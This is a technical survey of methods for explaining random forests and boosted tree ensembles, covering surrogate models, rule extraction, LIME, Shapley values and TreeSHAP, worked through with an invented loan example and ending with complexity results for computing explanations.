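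Vidal's group left open whether the regions without data help a forest predict new cases. Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, wrote that the purpose of these regions was still unclear.

In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) simplified each tree in AdaBoost models of 100 trees and merged any that always gave the same answers. This removed more than 15% of the leaves on ten of 12 data sets without changing any prediction or probability, but only 3% on data about cell nuclei. The variables there include area and perimeter, and the method has to preserve differences between trees even if they only affect nuclei with a large area and a small perimeter, another combination that hardly exists.

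Some of a forest's size comes from repetition. Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, removed whole trees and reweighted the rest so that the model's answer stayed the same for every input. In random forests of 200 trees with one test each, about 20% of the trees were enough. With three levels of tests, 59% were needed. Deeper trees seem to repeat each other less, and the trees in an ordinary random forest are much deeper than this. Likewise, nobody has shown that merging would shrink a forest of 500 deep trees to 33 leaves.

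Finally, a merged tree can be huge because trees are a poor way to express a vote. Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* that the smallest equivalent tree can grow exponentially with the number of trees in the ensemble. In their example, each tree checks whether one whole number is even or odd, and the ensemble determines whether most of the numbers are even, which a person can do by counting. With 11 numbers, each from 1 to 8, the ensemble has 77 tests, but by their formula a single tree would need more than 760,000.

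## Condensing a forest into one tree or a few rules, and fitting a simple model instead

A single tree that always gives the same answer as a forest can have thousands of leaves. Most methods for condensing a forest therefore produce a smaller model that usually, but not always, agrees with it. Some fit a simple model to the forest's predictions, some pick or build a typical tree, and others extract a few rules.

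### Training a simple model on the forest's predictions

The easiest way to make a surrogate is to replace the true answers in the training data with the forest's predictions and train a simple model on the relabeled data. For the loan example, this means recording the forest's vote for each applicant and growing a small tree to reproduce those votes.

With only one test, the tree might predict repayment if income is above 40 and default otherwise. It would then agree with the forest in 10 of the 12 cells. They disagree on applicants who earn 30 to 40 and owe at most 10, for whom the forest predicts repayment, and on those who earn 40 to 50 and owe more than 20, for whom it predicts default. The tree's fidelity depends on the share of applicants in those two cells. It is 83% if applicants are spread evenly over the grid, but 98% if only one in 50 falls in those two cells combined.

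Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with several kinds of simple model in *Interpreting Random Forests*. An ordinary tree makes the same prediction for everyone in a leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate a steady slope. A variant called SLIM instead puts a weighted sum of the input variables in each leaf. The program fits one weighted sum to the cases on each side of every possible cut and keeps the cut with the smallest total squared error. If the forest's income predictions rise by $4,000 per year of schooling in cities and $1,000 elsewhere, SLIM needs only one cut, while an ordinary tree needs many. But the reader then has to work through a formula at the end of the path.

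### Choosing or building a typical tree

Another approach picks the tree with the smallest average distance from the other trees in the forest. The distance can depend on which variables the trees test and how near the top they test them. In the loan forest, trees A and B test both income and debt, while tree C tests only income. Tree A is the most representative because it tests the same variables as B and, like C, starts with income. Like the one-test tree, it agrees with the forest in ten of the 12 cells, but not the same ten.

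The most representative tree in a real forest can be as deep as the others, and some of its tests may be there by chance. A newer method builds an artificial representative tree from the top down. At each step, it tries many tests and keeps the one that brings the new tree closest to the forest. Each leaf then predicts the most common true outcome among its training examples. The method doesn't directly optimize for agreement with the forest's predictions.

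### Extracting, pruning and selecting rules

*Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) illustrates rule extraction with an invented game. A coach picks ten of 20 players, and the team wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 is on it. Deng trained a 100-tree variant of a random forest on 100 such games and extracted 1,835 different sets of conditions. One rule predicts a loss if players 1, 2 and 19 are all absent, although player 19 has no effect on the result.

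The inTrees program prunes a rule by trying to remove one condition at a time. It drops the condition if the rule's error rises by less than 5% of its previous value. Suppose that a rule with three conditions is wrong in 10% of the cases it covers:

- Without the third condition, the error would double to 20%, so the condition stays.
- Without the second, the error would be 10.4%, a rise of only 4%, so the program drops it.
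- Without the first, the error would go from 10.4% to 30%, so the condition stays.

In the game, pruning removes player 19 from the rule, which then covers 22% of the games instead of 7% and still makes no errors.

Next, the program arranges the best rules in a list. It picks the rule with the lowest error. If rules tie, it prefers the one that covers more cases, then the shorter one. It sets aside the cases this rule covers, re-evaluates the other rules on the remaining cases, and picks again. For the game, the final list has two rules and a default. The team wins if player 2 plays without player 1 or if player 1 plays without player 2, and otherwise it loses.

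Other methods select rules differently. SIRUS grows a forest in which thresholds can only come from a short list, so the same rule can turn up in many trees, and keeps the rules that recur most often. RuleFit turns each rule into a variable that is 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it does not. It then fits a weighted sum of these variables and the original ones by minimising

misfit + λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

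The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and those rules drop out.

RuleFit can discard a rule but cannot shorten it. Liu and colleagues devised a method that does both, by letting a rule end at any branching point as well as at a leaf. A path with six conditions can be cut to a rule with two, but the method then can't also use rules that continue below that point. It searches for the rules and weights that give the smallest squared error within a set limit, such as ten rules. Ten rules extracted from their boosted model of household income account for 50% of the variation, compared with 55% for the full model.

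They also condensed a boosted model of how long patients stay in intensive care, and printed the ten resulting rules as a scorecard. The user starts with the average stay and adds or subtracts days for each rule that applies. Suppose that a patient meets the conditions of three rules:

| Rule | Days |
|---|---|
| On a ventilator, not first admitted to the cardiac surgery unit, no non-invasive ventilation | +2.35 |
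| Highest plateau pressure (a ventilator reading) at most 23.35 | −1.82 |
| At most seven different diagnosis codes | −0.85 |

The prediction is 0.32 days less than the average stay. Anyone can do this sum, whereas the original model has 1,000 trees.

Both inTrees and the method of Liu's group fit their rules to the true outcomes rather than to the ensemble's predictions. The rules can therefore be more accurate than the ensemble, but they no longer describe it where they correct its errors. *Forest-ORE* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) gives an example with invented data that include an irrelevant variable. The forest was right in 90% of cases and four rules extracted from it were right in every case, so the rules contradicted the forest in 10% of cases.

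Haddouchi and Berrado also measured fidelity on 36 data sets. Their rules covered 95% of new cases on average and agreed with the forest on about 95% of those. Cases the rules didn't cover got a default answer, which matched the forest only about 55% of the time. The inTrees lists covered only 82% of cases and agreed with the forest on 92% of those.

### Twelve methods compared

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods on forests of 500 trees. They used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 benchmark data sets, 28 with a numeric outcome and 39 with a class as the outcome. They measured how much each short model's predictions differed from the forest's on new cases, and how much the variables it used differed from those in the forest's individual trees. They measured size by counting tests, rule conditions or coefficients.

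| Method | What it produces | Where it did well | Size in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | A tree with a weighted sum in each leaf | Predicting the forest's numbers: closest on 23 of 28 data sets | Usually under 10 tests, plus the sums |
| inTrees | An ordered list of rules | Predicting the forest's classes: best average rank on 39 data sets | 5 to 9 conditions for classes |
| Most representative tree | One of the forest's own trees | Using the same variables as the forest | 25 to 76 tests for classes, up to 671 for numbers |
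| Artificial representative tree | One new tree | Staying small | 2 to 5 tests |
| SIRUS | Ten weighted rules | Using the same variables, for numbers: runner-up | 14 or 15 conditions |

A plain linear model was among the three closest to the forest's predictions on 14 of the 28 numerical data sets, though it beat SLIM on only three. Where the two are about equally close, the researchers recommend the linear model because it applies one set of weights to everybody.

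The main results are rankings, which show which surrogate is closest but not whether it is close enough to rely on. The size counts also make SLIM look simpler than it is, because they leave out the weights in its leaves. Six of the 12 methods were left out of the classification tests, mostly because their software could not handle classes. Node Harvest, which averages overlapping rules, produced results for only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets, and the artificial representative tree ran past a 24-hour limit on two. The maintainers of R's main software library have also removed the packages for inTrees, SIRUS and Node Harvest because of unresolved faults, so users have to get them from an archive.

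### The same predictions from different variables

A surrogate that reproduces a forest's predictions well may use different variables from the forest. In a simulation of Deng's team game, RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions but was a poor match for the variables the forest used. The linear model did the same in simulations where each variable had a simple additive effect.

The opposite happened in a simulation with eight relevant variables and 92 irrelevant ones. The most representative tree used all 100, so it matched the forest's variables most closely, but its predictions were the furthest from the forest's. Node Harvest typically used seven of the relevant variables and none of the irrelevant ones. It would therefore tell a scientist more about what affects the outcome, but it wouldn't show someone checking the forest that the forest's trees use irrelevant variables.

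Even a perfect match in variables proves little. In one simulation with only two variables, ten methods got a perfect score because they used both.

The loan forest shows how surrogates that use different variables can make the same predictions. Suppose every applicant who earns more than 40 owes at most 10, and everyone else owes more than 10. One surrogate predicts repayment if income is above 40, and another if debt is at most 10. Both agree with the forest for every applicant, so their fidelity is equal. But they can disagree with the forest when an applicant's circumstances change. If an applicant who earns 45 and owes 5 drops to an income of 35, the forest still predicts repayment, but the income surrogate switches to default. If the income drops to 25, the forest predicts default, but the debt surrogate still predicts repayment.

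Rudin thinks that journalists at ProPublica made this kind of mistake when they investigated COMPAS, the secret re-arrest score. They fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin says that COMPAS seems not to be linear. If so, the race term may have reflected nonlinear effects of age and criminal history. COMPAS may still depend on race, but a surrogate of this kind cannot settle the question.

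### Rudin's case for a simple model from the start

Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should train an interpretable model in the first place. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, which in Rudin's view makes both models hard to trust. A user can catch these errors by running both models on the same case and comparing the answers, but it is harder to notice when the models agree for different reasons.

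Users of a black box with a surrogate also have two models to check for faults, and a model with many inputs creates more chances for clerical errors. If 1% of entries contain a typing mistake, about 73% of forms with 130 entries have at least one mistake.

The argument would be weaker if simple models were much less accurate. Rudin denies that they have to be, at least for tables of meaningful variables such as age or income. One example is a list of rules for predicting re-arrest within two years:

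- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS program found this list by minimising the share of errors plus a penalty for each rule. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. However, Rudin considers COMPAS secret rather than complicated, so matching it is little evidence of how a rule list would compare with a forest. A 2018 credit-scoring contest provides a better comparison. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model by Rudin and colleagues did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

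Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance far more by using interpretable models to find errors in the data, then correcting those errors and training again.

According to Rudin, such results occur because a data set often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy. A Rashomon set contains all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Breiman's two forests for the vowel data, which were almost equally accurate, would both belong to such a set. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

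This is a reason to expect accurate simple models, but it does not prove that one exists for any particular data set. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common. Finding a good simple model can also be computationally hard, although CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data. When the set is large, a small change in the data can produce a completely different model. Experts can choose a model from the set that makes sense to them, but the three rules above are then one accurate summary among many, and may not show why people are re-arrested.

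Rudin suggests that regulators could forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### What a simple model costs in accuracy

The usual reply to Rudin is that simple models lose accuracy on some tasks, but in the intensive-care data most of the apparent loss came from using the wrong simple model. The boosted model accounts for 32% of the variation in length of stay, and the scorecard of ten rules accounts for 31%. A single tree accounts for only 21%, and a sparse linear model for 19%.

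The loss of accuracy is sometimes larger. Across 25 data sets, ten rules typically explained about a tenth less variation than the full ensemble. Haddouchi and Berrado found that forests were still the most accurate models overall on their 36 data sets, and that the gaps between methods were wider on data sets with more than two classes.

Starting from an ensemble can help find a simple model. The rule sets from Liu's group predicted better than equally small models that other programs built directly from the data. Deng's rule lists made significantly fewer errors than ordinary single trees on 13 of 20 data sets and significantly more on five. On tic-tac-toe positions, the error fell from 9.4% to 0.2%. The inventors ran these tests themselves, and in a comparison by Mairhöfer's group, Deng's inTrees method was among the least accurate for numerical outcomes. Still, the results fit Rudin's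 view that black boxes can be useful for exploring data even if the final model should be simple.

Billa et al. ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, and their results show how much accuracy depends on the choice of simple model. On the 137 data sets with numerical outcomes, the best method was the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind. Linear models did worst, so anyone who tries only linear regression is likely to overestimate how much accuracy they lose by using an interpretable model. The study did not include forests or deep networks, so it cannot show how much accuracy a user gives up by avoiding them.

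On the 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the scores overlapped so much that most methods had no clear rank, as the Rashomon argument would lead one to expect. However, a tie among simple models does not imply a tie with a forest. Billa's group also trained a random forest to predict from a data set's characteristics which simple method would do better. Its predictions worked for numerical outcomes but rarely for yes-or-no ones, so people have to try several methods.

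The most accurate of these models are not always the easiest to run by hand. Billa's group classes the explainable boosting machine as decomposable rather than simulatable, because a person can inspect each curve but may have to add up dozens of them. They class symbolic regression as simulatable, and for numerical outcomes it had no significant disadvantage in accuracy. They also tested a program that searches for the best sparse tree, which produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method with nearly the same accuracy but took about 100 times as long to train.

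Images and text pose a different problem because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6" would be short but useless. Rudin concedes that sparsity makes no sense for pixels, and proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network scores how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples, then adds the weighted scores. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. A person can follow the final sum, but a deep network still computes the similarity scores.

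## Scoring each input's contribution to a prediction: LIME and Shapley values

Someone who is refused a loan usually wants to know which figures on the application counted against them, and does not need a model of the whole random forest to find out. Attribution methods try to answer this narrower question by scoring each input variable's contribution to the prediction.

### The forest's own importance scores

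Most software for random forests offers two global scores. Impurity importance adds up how much the tests on a variable reduce impurity across all the trees. Permutation importance shuffles one variable's values among the cases and records how much accuracy falls.

Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a steady job and no missed payments. Of 100 past applicants, 40 have both, 10 have only the job, 10 have only the clean record and 40 have neither. If a tree tests the job first, that test lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.16, and the payment test then lowers it to 0. Impurity importance therefore gives the job a score of 0.32 and the payment record 0.16, although the rule treats them alike. A tree that tested the record first would reverse the scores. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to considering the variables only in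 the tree's order. Averaging over many randomised trees reduces it. Impurity importance also favours variables with many different values, because a variable with hundreds of possible cuts has more chances than a yes-or-no variable to fit the training data by luck.

Shuffling either variable here produces about 25 wrong answers per 100 applicants, so the method treats the two equally. It works less well when variables carry the same information. If some trees use yearly income and others use monthly pay, shuffling one adds few errors because the other is still intact, so both can look unimportant. Shuffling also tests the forest on impossible applicants, with a high yearly income and low monthly pay.

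### LIME: a weighted sum near one input

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a local surrogate around a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model. For a text or a picture, it takes these steps:

1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of the picture.
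2. Make thousands of variants by removing words or greying out patches at random.
3. Run the black box on every variant.
4. Give each variant the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the user chooses.
5. Choose a few parts, at most K, and fit a weighted sum of them that minimises the total of weight × (black box's output − surrogate's output)².

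The K coefficients are LIME's explanation. For tabular data, LIME draws new values for the variables instead of removing parts of the input. Using 5,000 variants, it explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% test accuracy. The explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned a pattern peculiar to this dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal.

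The result depends on the width, as the three-tree loan forest shows. The forest predicts repayment for an applicant who earns 35 and owes 5 (both in thousands of dollars). At that level of debt, it predicts default for incomes up to 30 and repayment above that. LIME fits a line to variants with incomes of 15, 25, 32, 35, 38, 45 and 55, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. With a width of 3, the line is almost flat, so income seems not to matter. With a width of 10, its slope is 0.039 per thousand dollars, and with a width of 100 it is 0.030. No straight line can show that a raise would leave the forest's prediction unchanged while a drop of 5 in income would reverse it.

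The choice of width also changes LIME's scores on real data. The default for tables is 0.75, with no justification given. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, 2022) tested other widths on a random forest trained on wine data. A width of 0.1 gave every variable a score of zero, and a width of 100 put the variables in a different order. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that variables the model does not use get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. But it also proves that a coefficient can cancel out at certain widths, so a zero doesn't show that the model ignores a variable.

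Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too nonlinear for a linear explanation to be accurate, even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate matches the model's predictions on the variants and showing the user the result.

### Shapley's formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Researchers later applied it to predictions, with the input variables as the members, and the software package SHAP made this popular. The score of variable i is

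φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where

- p is the number of input variables,
- S is a set of variables that does not contain i, and the sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one,
- |S| is the number of variables in S, and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1),
- v(S) is the model's average output when only the variables in S are known,
- S ∪ {i} is the set S with i added.

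The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The second is the change in the output when i becomes known in addition to those in S. The score is therefore the average change that i makes over all orders.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, explains that Shapley chose this formula because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, interchangeable variables must get equal scores, a variable that never changes v must get zero, and the scores for the sum of two models must be the sums of their scores.

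For the loan forest, suppose that applicants are spread evenly over the 12 cells of the grid, half of which lead to repayment. For the applicant who earns 35 and owes 5:

- v(nothing known) = 1/2
- v(income) = 1/3, because one of the three debt ranges leads to repayment at this income
- v(debt) = 3/4, because three of the four income ranges lead to repayment at this debt
- v(income and debt) = 1

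There are two possible orders, so each has a weight of one half:

income: ½ × [(1/3 − 1/2) + (1 − 3/4)] = 1/24

debt: ½ × [(3/4 − 1/2) + (1 − 1/3)] = 11/24

The scores add up to 1/2, the difference between this prediction and the average. The same calculation for the two other applicants from the earlier example gives quite different scores:

| Income | Debt | Income's score | Debt's score |
|---|---|---|---|
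| 45 | 15 | 8/24 | 4/24 |
| 35 | 5 | 1/24 | 11/24 |
| 60 | 25 | 15/24 | −3/24 |

The third applicant's scores fit common sense, since this applicant has a high income and too much debt. The second row is easier to misread because income has a score near zero, even though this applicant would lose the loan if their income fell below 30.

### What stands in for a missing variable

A model needs a value for every variable, so v(S) depends on what replaces the unknown ones. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) defines three common versions. Conditional scores average over cases that share the known values. Interventional scores draw the unknown values from the whole population, whatever the known values are. Baseline scores copy the unknown values from one reference case.

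These choices matter when variables are correlated. Suppose that half of all applicants earn 45 and owe 5, and the other half earn 35 and owe 15. The model is tree C from the loan forest, which predicts repayment if income is above 40 and never looks at debt. For an applicant who earns 45 and owes 5, the results are:

| Version | v(nothing) | v(income) | v(debt) | v(both) | Income's score | Debt's score |
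|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Baseline (earns 35, owes 15) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Debt gets half of the credit in the conditional version because a debt of 5 implies an income of 45. If the reference applicant earned 45 and owed 15, both baseline scores would be zero, because the tree gives that applicant the same answer.

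In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an equivalent example to argue for the interventional version. They reason that because a program's inputs cause its output, an input's influence should be measured by setting that input and leaving the others alone. However, interventional scores then include the tree's answers for applicants who earn 45 and owe 15, and there are no such applicants. A model can behave arbitrarily on such missing combinations, which filled most of the leaves in Vidal's merged trees.

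Janzing's argument seems right for someone checking what a program does with its inputs. But if a lender's model relies on postcode and does not use race, race would get an interventional score of zero, so an auditor looking for indirect discrimination would need more than that score.

### TreeSHAP

The number of sets S doubles with every extra variable and passes a million at 20. Lundberg and colleagues developed a shortcut for trees, TreeSHAP, which goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of sets of each size that reaches each leaf. For T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, the number of steps grows in proportion to T × L × D², compared with T × L × p × 2ᵖ for the direct method, where p is the number of variables. With 500 trees of 64 leaves, a depth of six and 20 variables, that is about 1.2 million steps instead of 671 billion, ignoring constant factors.

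In its usual, "path-dependent" form, TreeSHAP has its own way of handling a missing variable. Where a tree tests that variable, the program follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training examples. The result can depend on how the tree is built. Take an applicant with a steady job and a clean record, and the tree that tests the job first:

- v(nothing) = 0.4
- v(job) = 0.8, because 40 of the 50 people with a job also have a clean record
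- v(record) = 0.5, because half of the examples take the branch for people with a job, which then leads to approval
- v(both) = 1

The job scores 0.45 and the record 0.15. For the tree that tests the record first, the record scores 0.45 and the job 0.15, even though both trees give the same answer for everyone. Interventional scores are 0.3 for each input in both trees. TreeSHAP averages over all orders to avoid the flaw in impurity importance, but the order of the tests still affects its scores through the way it handles missing values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) demonstrates this with two other trees, and shows that path-dependent scores do not approach either the conditional or the interventional ones even with very large data sets. Lundberg's group also provides an interventional version, which takes longer to run as the number of background cases grows.

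TreeSHAP also relies on adding up the scores of separate trees. This works for boosted models and for forests that average their trees' outputs, but a majority vote isn't a sum, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that Shapley values for voting ensembles are intractable in general. A user can instead explain the share of trees that vote for repayment. For the applicant who earns 35 and owes 5, this share is 2/3. With applicants spread evenly over the grid, debt scores 7/24 and income scores −1/8, whereas income's score for the verdict itself was slightly positive.

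Later work has mostly made the calculation faster. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the fact that a variable's Shapley value is also the expected change in the prediction from learning that variable when each other variable is known with probability q, averaged over q from 0 to 1. For debt in the first loan example, the expected change is (1 − q) × 1/4 + q × 2/3, which averages to 11/24 as before. The program calculates the expected change at eight fixed values of q, which is enough for the precision of the computer's numbers even in deep trees. It ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and the boosting library XGBoost has adopted it. The scores are still path-dependent, so they can differ between equivalent trees.

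### One number for each variable

An input can have a low score because its large effects cancel out. In the first loan example, learning the income alone lowers the expected output by 1/6, and learning the debt alone raises it by 1/4. If these effects simply added, learning both would raise it by 1/12, but it actually rises by 1/2. The remaining 5/12 is an interaction, because this income is enough only when debt is low. Shapley's formula gives half of the interaction to each variable, so income's score is −1/6 + 5/24 = 1/24.

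Lundberg and colleagues therefore also compute interaction values, a table with each variable's own effect on the diagonal and pairwise interactions elsewhere. This recovers the −1/6 and the 5/12, but it makes the explanation much longer. One of their medical models has 333 variables, which form 55,278 pairs. Pairs also do not capture interactions among three or more variables. Another option is to score groups of variables. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, and that scores for whole groups can avoid this failure.

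### Different methods and different models

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They minded when the top variables differed between methods, or when a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan under one method and towards granting it under another. They did not mind differences in the numbers alone, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things.

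The researchers then compared LIME, a sampling method for Shapley values called KernelSHAP, and four gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. On a network trained on COMPAS data with seven variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news texts, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when both scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

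Agreement between two methods is also not strong evidence that their scores are correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods built on the usual conditions tend to give similar scores, so two of them may agree because they share those conditions.

Rankings can also change when the same method is applied to a retrained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that with correlated variables, no global ranking can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If two equally good models rely on income and debt in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same must contradict one of them or leave the two variables tied. They found this instability in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models reduced reversals to below 1%, but left interchangeable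 variables tied.

This is another example of the Rashomon set, and it matters most to scientists who want to learn which variables affect an outcome. A bank that has to explain the one model it uses can still compute that model's scores exactly, but scores averaged over 25 models would not describe that model.

### What scores cannot reveal about behaviour

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the variable would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that changing it would do nothing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their main theorem concerns one input, one variable, and the model's behaviour while that variable stays within a distance δ of its current value. It has four conditions:

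- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over a baseline distribution.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single variables, each variable gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model.
- The variable can take any value in an interval that extends beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline gives some probability to the part of that interval more than δ away.
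- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each behaviour that the user wants to tell apart, it contains every model that behaves this way within δ, whatever the other variables are, and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere.

Suppose a user has to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. For each behaviour, take the probability that the user recognises it correctly, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, and tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

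For example, two models use only income, and the reference applicant earns 20. Both models output 0.4 at an income of 20 and 0.6 at 35, so a complete method gives income a score of 0.2 in both. But between 30 and 40, one model's output rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and the other's falls from 0.65 to 0.55. The score depends on the distance from the reference, so it doesn't show what happens near 35, which is what the user wants to know.

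Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a method for networks, are both complete and linear, so Caraker's group is mistaken in describing the theorem as proof that these two properties cannot coexist. The theorem does not cover LIME, or linear models, because their class is too simple. Forests do not strictly meet the fourth condition either, because their output changes in steps, but the example works just as well with one step up or down near 35.

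Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, since the worst case may not be typical. For a simple family of one-variable curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction for the curve in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether the scores showed if raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images.

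### Narrower questions and repeated queries

The scores can still be correct for a different purpose. A Shapley value is an input's share, under one rule, of the difference between a prediction and a reference, and the theorem does not contradict that. Sarpong and Commey argue that scores have meaning only relative to the choices behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report the baseline and the treatment of missing variables. This would settle many apparent disagreements, but an applicant still would not know from the scores whether a raise would help.

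For that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the variable, and the user wants to know if it ever exceeds ε, starting from zero, within a distance δ. After n random queries, the chance of noticing is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance. The number grows quickly when several variables can change together, to roughly 20,000 for ten.

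A forest has no such limit L because its output jumps, but it jumps only at the forest's thresholds. One query in each interval between thresholds is enough to show exactly how the prediction changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. For the applicant who earns 35 and owes 5, four queries show that the forest predicts default up to an income of 30 and repayment above it, which none of the scores showed. With nine variables and five thresholds each, checking every variable separately takes at most 54 queries, but checking every combination takes about ten million.

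## What is proved about the difficulty of computing explanations

A program that checks every combination of input values can answer almost any question about a model, but 40 yes-or-no variables have about a trillion combinations. Complexity theorists study which questions can be answered much faster and which probably cannot.

### What theorists ask about a prediction

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a model to reject papers. An editor might tell an author that the model would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. This describes a minimum change, the smallest number of input variables that would have to change to alter the prediction. Or the editor might say that the model rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points.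 Those two facts are a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are.

In the three-tree loan forest, income is a sufficient reason for the applicant who earns 60 and owes 25, because the forest predicts repayment for everyone who earns more than 50. For the applicant who earns 45 and owes 15, neither variable is enough alone, so the smallest sufficient reason contains both. For each applicant, the minimum change is one variable, because a large enough drop in income reverses the prediction.

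Theorists also study the share of inputs that get a given prediction when some values are held fixed. With debt fixed at 25, only one of the four income ranges leads to a prediction of repayment, so the share is 1/4. Shapley scores are calculated from such shares.

The results sort these questions into classes:

- P: a program can find the answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
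- NP: a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but finding one may take far longer.
- coNP: a program can check a counterexample in polynomial time, but showing that there is none may take far longer.
- Σ₂ᵖ: even checking a proposed solution may mean solving a coNP problem.
- #P: the task is to count the solutions.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Hardness for any class but P rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and NP differ. Most researchers believe they do, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had regarded this as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late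 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

### Single trees, linear models and networks

The table combines the results of Barceló's group with those of *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, which added ensembles and Shapley scores. The linear model gives a yes-or-no answer by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. The Shapley results assume that the input variables are independent.

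| Question | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these variables settle the prediction? | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the minimum change? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What share of inputs gets this prediction? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
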